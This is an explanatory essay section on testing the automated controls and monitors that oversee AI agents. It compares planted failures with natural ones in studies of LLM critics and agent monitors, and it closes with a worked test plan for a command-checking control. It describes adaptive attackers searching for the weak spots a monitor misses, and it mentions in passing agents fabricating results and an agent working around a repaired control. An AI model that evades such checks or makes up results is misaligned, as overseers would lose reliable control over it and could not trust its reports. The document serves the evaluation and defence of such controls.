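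In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to critique code by paying experienced programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. They asked the programmers to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three tries. Most of the training data came from this process. The resulting critics still did well on naturally occurring errors, where reviewers preferred their critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless, mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

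That is good evidence that training on planted failures can help with natural ones. But a miss rate measured on planted failures may still be inaccurate for natural ones. The planted bugs were more severe on average than the natural bugs and harder for people to spot. The natural bugs were probably easier to spot than typical ones, because a person had already caught them.

The newer *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found a difference in the other direction when it asked 12 language models to review code that describes computer chips. For each of 42 designs, it included a correct version, a version with a real bug that a language model had made, and a version with a single planted change. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both comparisons (22% and 21%). A test with planted bugs would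 therefore have measured the false alarm rate accurately but underestimated the miss rate by about a factor of three.

The two results are consistent if the way a bug is planted affects how hard it is to catch. A mechanical change to one symbol is easy to spot, while a bug that a person has refined until a checker misses it is harder to catch than most. Testers who don't compare their planted cases with natural ones can't tell whether they are overestimating or underestimating the miss rate.

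Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, tried a third method. They asked a coding agent to add a feature to a program and kept the cases in which it accidentally broke something. They also told the same agent to introduce bugs deliberately. The deliberate bugs were mostly of a few kinds, while the accidental ones covered a range closer to that of bugs in human-written code. Claude Sonnet 4 could repair 54.6% of the deliberate bugs and 41.4% of the accidental ones. However, the accidental bugs were unrealistic in at least one way, since they came from changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 to 2.6 in the two collections of human bugs. The repair rates also don't directly measure how hard the bugs are to notice. Still, the method suits tests of accidental failures because the agent makes real mistakes while attempting an ordinary task.

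The most worrying result for agents, though from a very small sample, is that monitors can catch injected failures yet miss natural ones. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors that learn what healthy runs look like and flag anything unusual. They caught between 48% and 100% of injected loops, in which an agent keeps repeating itself, depending on the dataset. But they ranked natural failures no better than chance unless recalibrated, and they caught only one of three natural cases in which an agent made something up. A separate planned study of such fabrications needed at least ten cases but produced only two in 55 runs, so Dubey makes no claim about how well the monitors detect them. Tests that rely on natural failures will often have too few cases.

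A planted failure can also look realistic but be easier to catch than a real one. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 programmers who tried to tell real bugs from artificial ones were right only 55% of the time. Mahmud's reviewers might also have been unable to tell which bugs were planted, but they still missed far fewer of the planted bugs than of the real ones.

There is less evidence on whether a control that works against one kind of threat also works against another. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, monitors that judged an agent's actions could separate harmful runs from harmless ones for both split-up tasks and prompt injection, while monitors that judged message content failed on injection. This partly supports Anthropic's approach of judging the action rather than its cause, but both threats were attacks, so the result doesn't show that a control tuned on accidents would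 stop either.

### Repairs that last and repairs that don't

Testing continues after release, when real failures begin to occur. Reliability engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system to record each failure, find its cause, fix it and check that the fix worked. If the fixes work, failures become rarer over time, which engineers call reliability growth.

To see growth, a team has to know how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars that four companies tested on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019. The companies had to report every disengagement, meaning each time a car left autonomous mode, and how far the cars had driven. The model assumes that

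expected disengagements in month *t* = miles driven × e^(α + β*t*),

where α sets a company's starting rate and β is negative if the cars are improving.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (could be chance) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (could be chance) |

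Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove much farther. A ranking based only on a list of incidents would have put it last. Waymo's monthly counts also varied about twice as much as independent events would. After Pan and colleagues accounted for this extra variation, they could not distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement from no change.

For agents, tool calls or hours of work could replace miles. Without such records, Pan and colleagues use stories about AI incidents to classify causes, not to calculate rates. A control's log is also incomplete, because it counts the actions the control blocked but not the harmful ones it allowed. To track misses, a team also has to review a random sample of allowed actions.

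Reliability growth fits accidents better than attacks, because fixing one cause of accidents doesn't make the others more frequent. An attacker who finds one route closed will try another. In this invented example, a control is weak on three types of action, which make up 10%, 5% and 1% of accidents. It misses 1% of everything else, and each repair lowers its miss rate on one weak type to 1%.

| | Accidents missed | Informed attacks missed |
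|---|---|---|
| Before any repair (weak types missed 60%, 50% and 40% of the time) | 9.7% | 60% |
| After repairing the most common type | 3.8% | 50% |
| After repairing the next | 1.4% | 40% |
| After repairing all three | 1.0% | 1% |

Two repairs remove most of the accidental misses, but the attacker still succeeds 40% of the time. The third repair prevents few accidental misses but reduces the attacker's success the most, at least until someone discovers a weak type that isn't in the table. The team would also have trouble finding the third type from accident reports, since it causes only 1% of accidents.

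The contrast has exceptions. An accident can return when a new model misreads something the old one understood, or when an honest agent looks for a way around the repaired control. Some repairs also hold against new attacks, as the result on Apollo's held-out set suggests. Still, a fall in the number of successful attacks is weak evidence of growth, because attackers may have been trying less often.

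Pan and colleagues recommend checking the effect of every change to a model, prompt, tool or policy, because results from the old configuration may no longer apply. Apollo similarly expects to repeat its campaigns when a developer releases a new version of a monitor or the models become riskier.

### A test plan for one control

Suppose a company wants to test an automated check on its coding agent's commands. All the numbers in this plan are invented.

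The team first defines a miss as any harmful action that takes effect. It then collects 300 harmful accidents and 300 harmful attacks. Each set covers four kinds of harm, with 75 cases of each. Because both sets have the same mix of harms, the team can compare the two causes directly, which wasn't possible with Anthropic's March figures.

To test against accidents, the team uses real incidents where it can and otherwise gives the agent ordinary tasks in which a mistake is likely. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, show one way to reuse real incidents by searching the history of public software projects and keeping repairs for which the version before the fix still showed the problem and the version after it didn't. People who know the check's rules write the attack cases. Someone outside the team that maintains the check keeps both sets of cases, so that nobody can tune the check to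 them.

A third set contains 3,000 harmless actions from real work, each from a different session because false alarms cluster within sessions. The team limits false alarms to 0.5% and uses the same check setting for all three sets. Otherwise it could report a low miss rate for attacks at a strict setting and few false alarms at a lenient one, even if no single setting achieved both. If the check blocks six of the 3,000 harmless actions, the false alarm rate is 0.2% and its 95% upper bound is about 0.4%, which is within the limit.

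The results might look like this:

| Kind of harm | Accidents missed, of 75 | Attacks missed, of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting shared data | 3 | 4 |
| Sending private data out | 2 | 6 |
| Weakening access rules | 6 | 27 |
| Interrupting a live service | 4 | 8 |
| All | 15 of 300 (5%) | 45 of 300 (15%) |

The 95% intervals are about 3% to 8% for accidents and 11% to 20% for attacks. Someone should look at every miss before acting on these figures. When Mahmud did this for the chip designs, six "bugs" that had accounted for half of all the misses turned out to be harmless quirks of the testing software. Someone should also look at a sample of the catches, since a check can block the right command for a reason that makes no sense and would fail on the next one.

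To estimate losses from accidents, the team would weight the four rates by how often each kind of accident happens in its own work. For attacks, it would use the highest of the four, which is 36% (27 of 75) for weakening access rules. The interval for that rate is about 25% to 48%. Running each case several times would barely narrow it. When Mahmud gave three models the same items five times each, the models returned the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of items. Testing more distinct cases would narrow it more. If the check missed none of 300 cases, the upper bound would be about 1%.

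The fixed attack set can't show what an adaptive attacker would do, so the team also has testers search for new attacks. The testers get full knowledge of the check and ten working days. They record each different attack that works, how many attempts it took and how long they needed to find it. The company reports these results separately and doesn't turn them into a percentage. The team adds each successful attack to a set of tests that every later version has to pass, and the testers write new cases to replace any that the maintainers have seen.

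The last part of the plan is a rule for changes, which the team decides in advance. After any change to the model, prompt, rules or tools, the team reruns all three sets and compares the verdicts case by case. False alarms have to stay within the limit, and neither set of harmful cases may have more than five new misses. The team chose five because two or three verdicts per set differed even between two runs of an unchanged version.

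Suppose a new version catches 20 attacks that the old one missed and misses five that the old one caught. Attack misses fall from 45 to 30, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about four times in 1,000. On accidents, the new version catches two that the old one missed but misses six that the old one caught, so total misses rise from 15 to 19. That increase could easily be chance, but six new misses is over the limit, so the team holds the version back until someone has checked whether the six share a cause.
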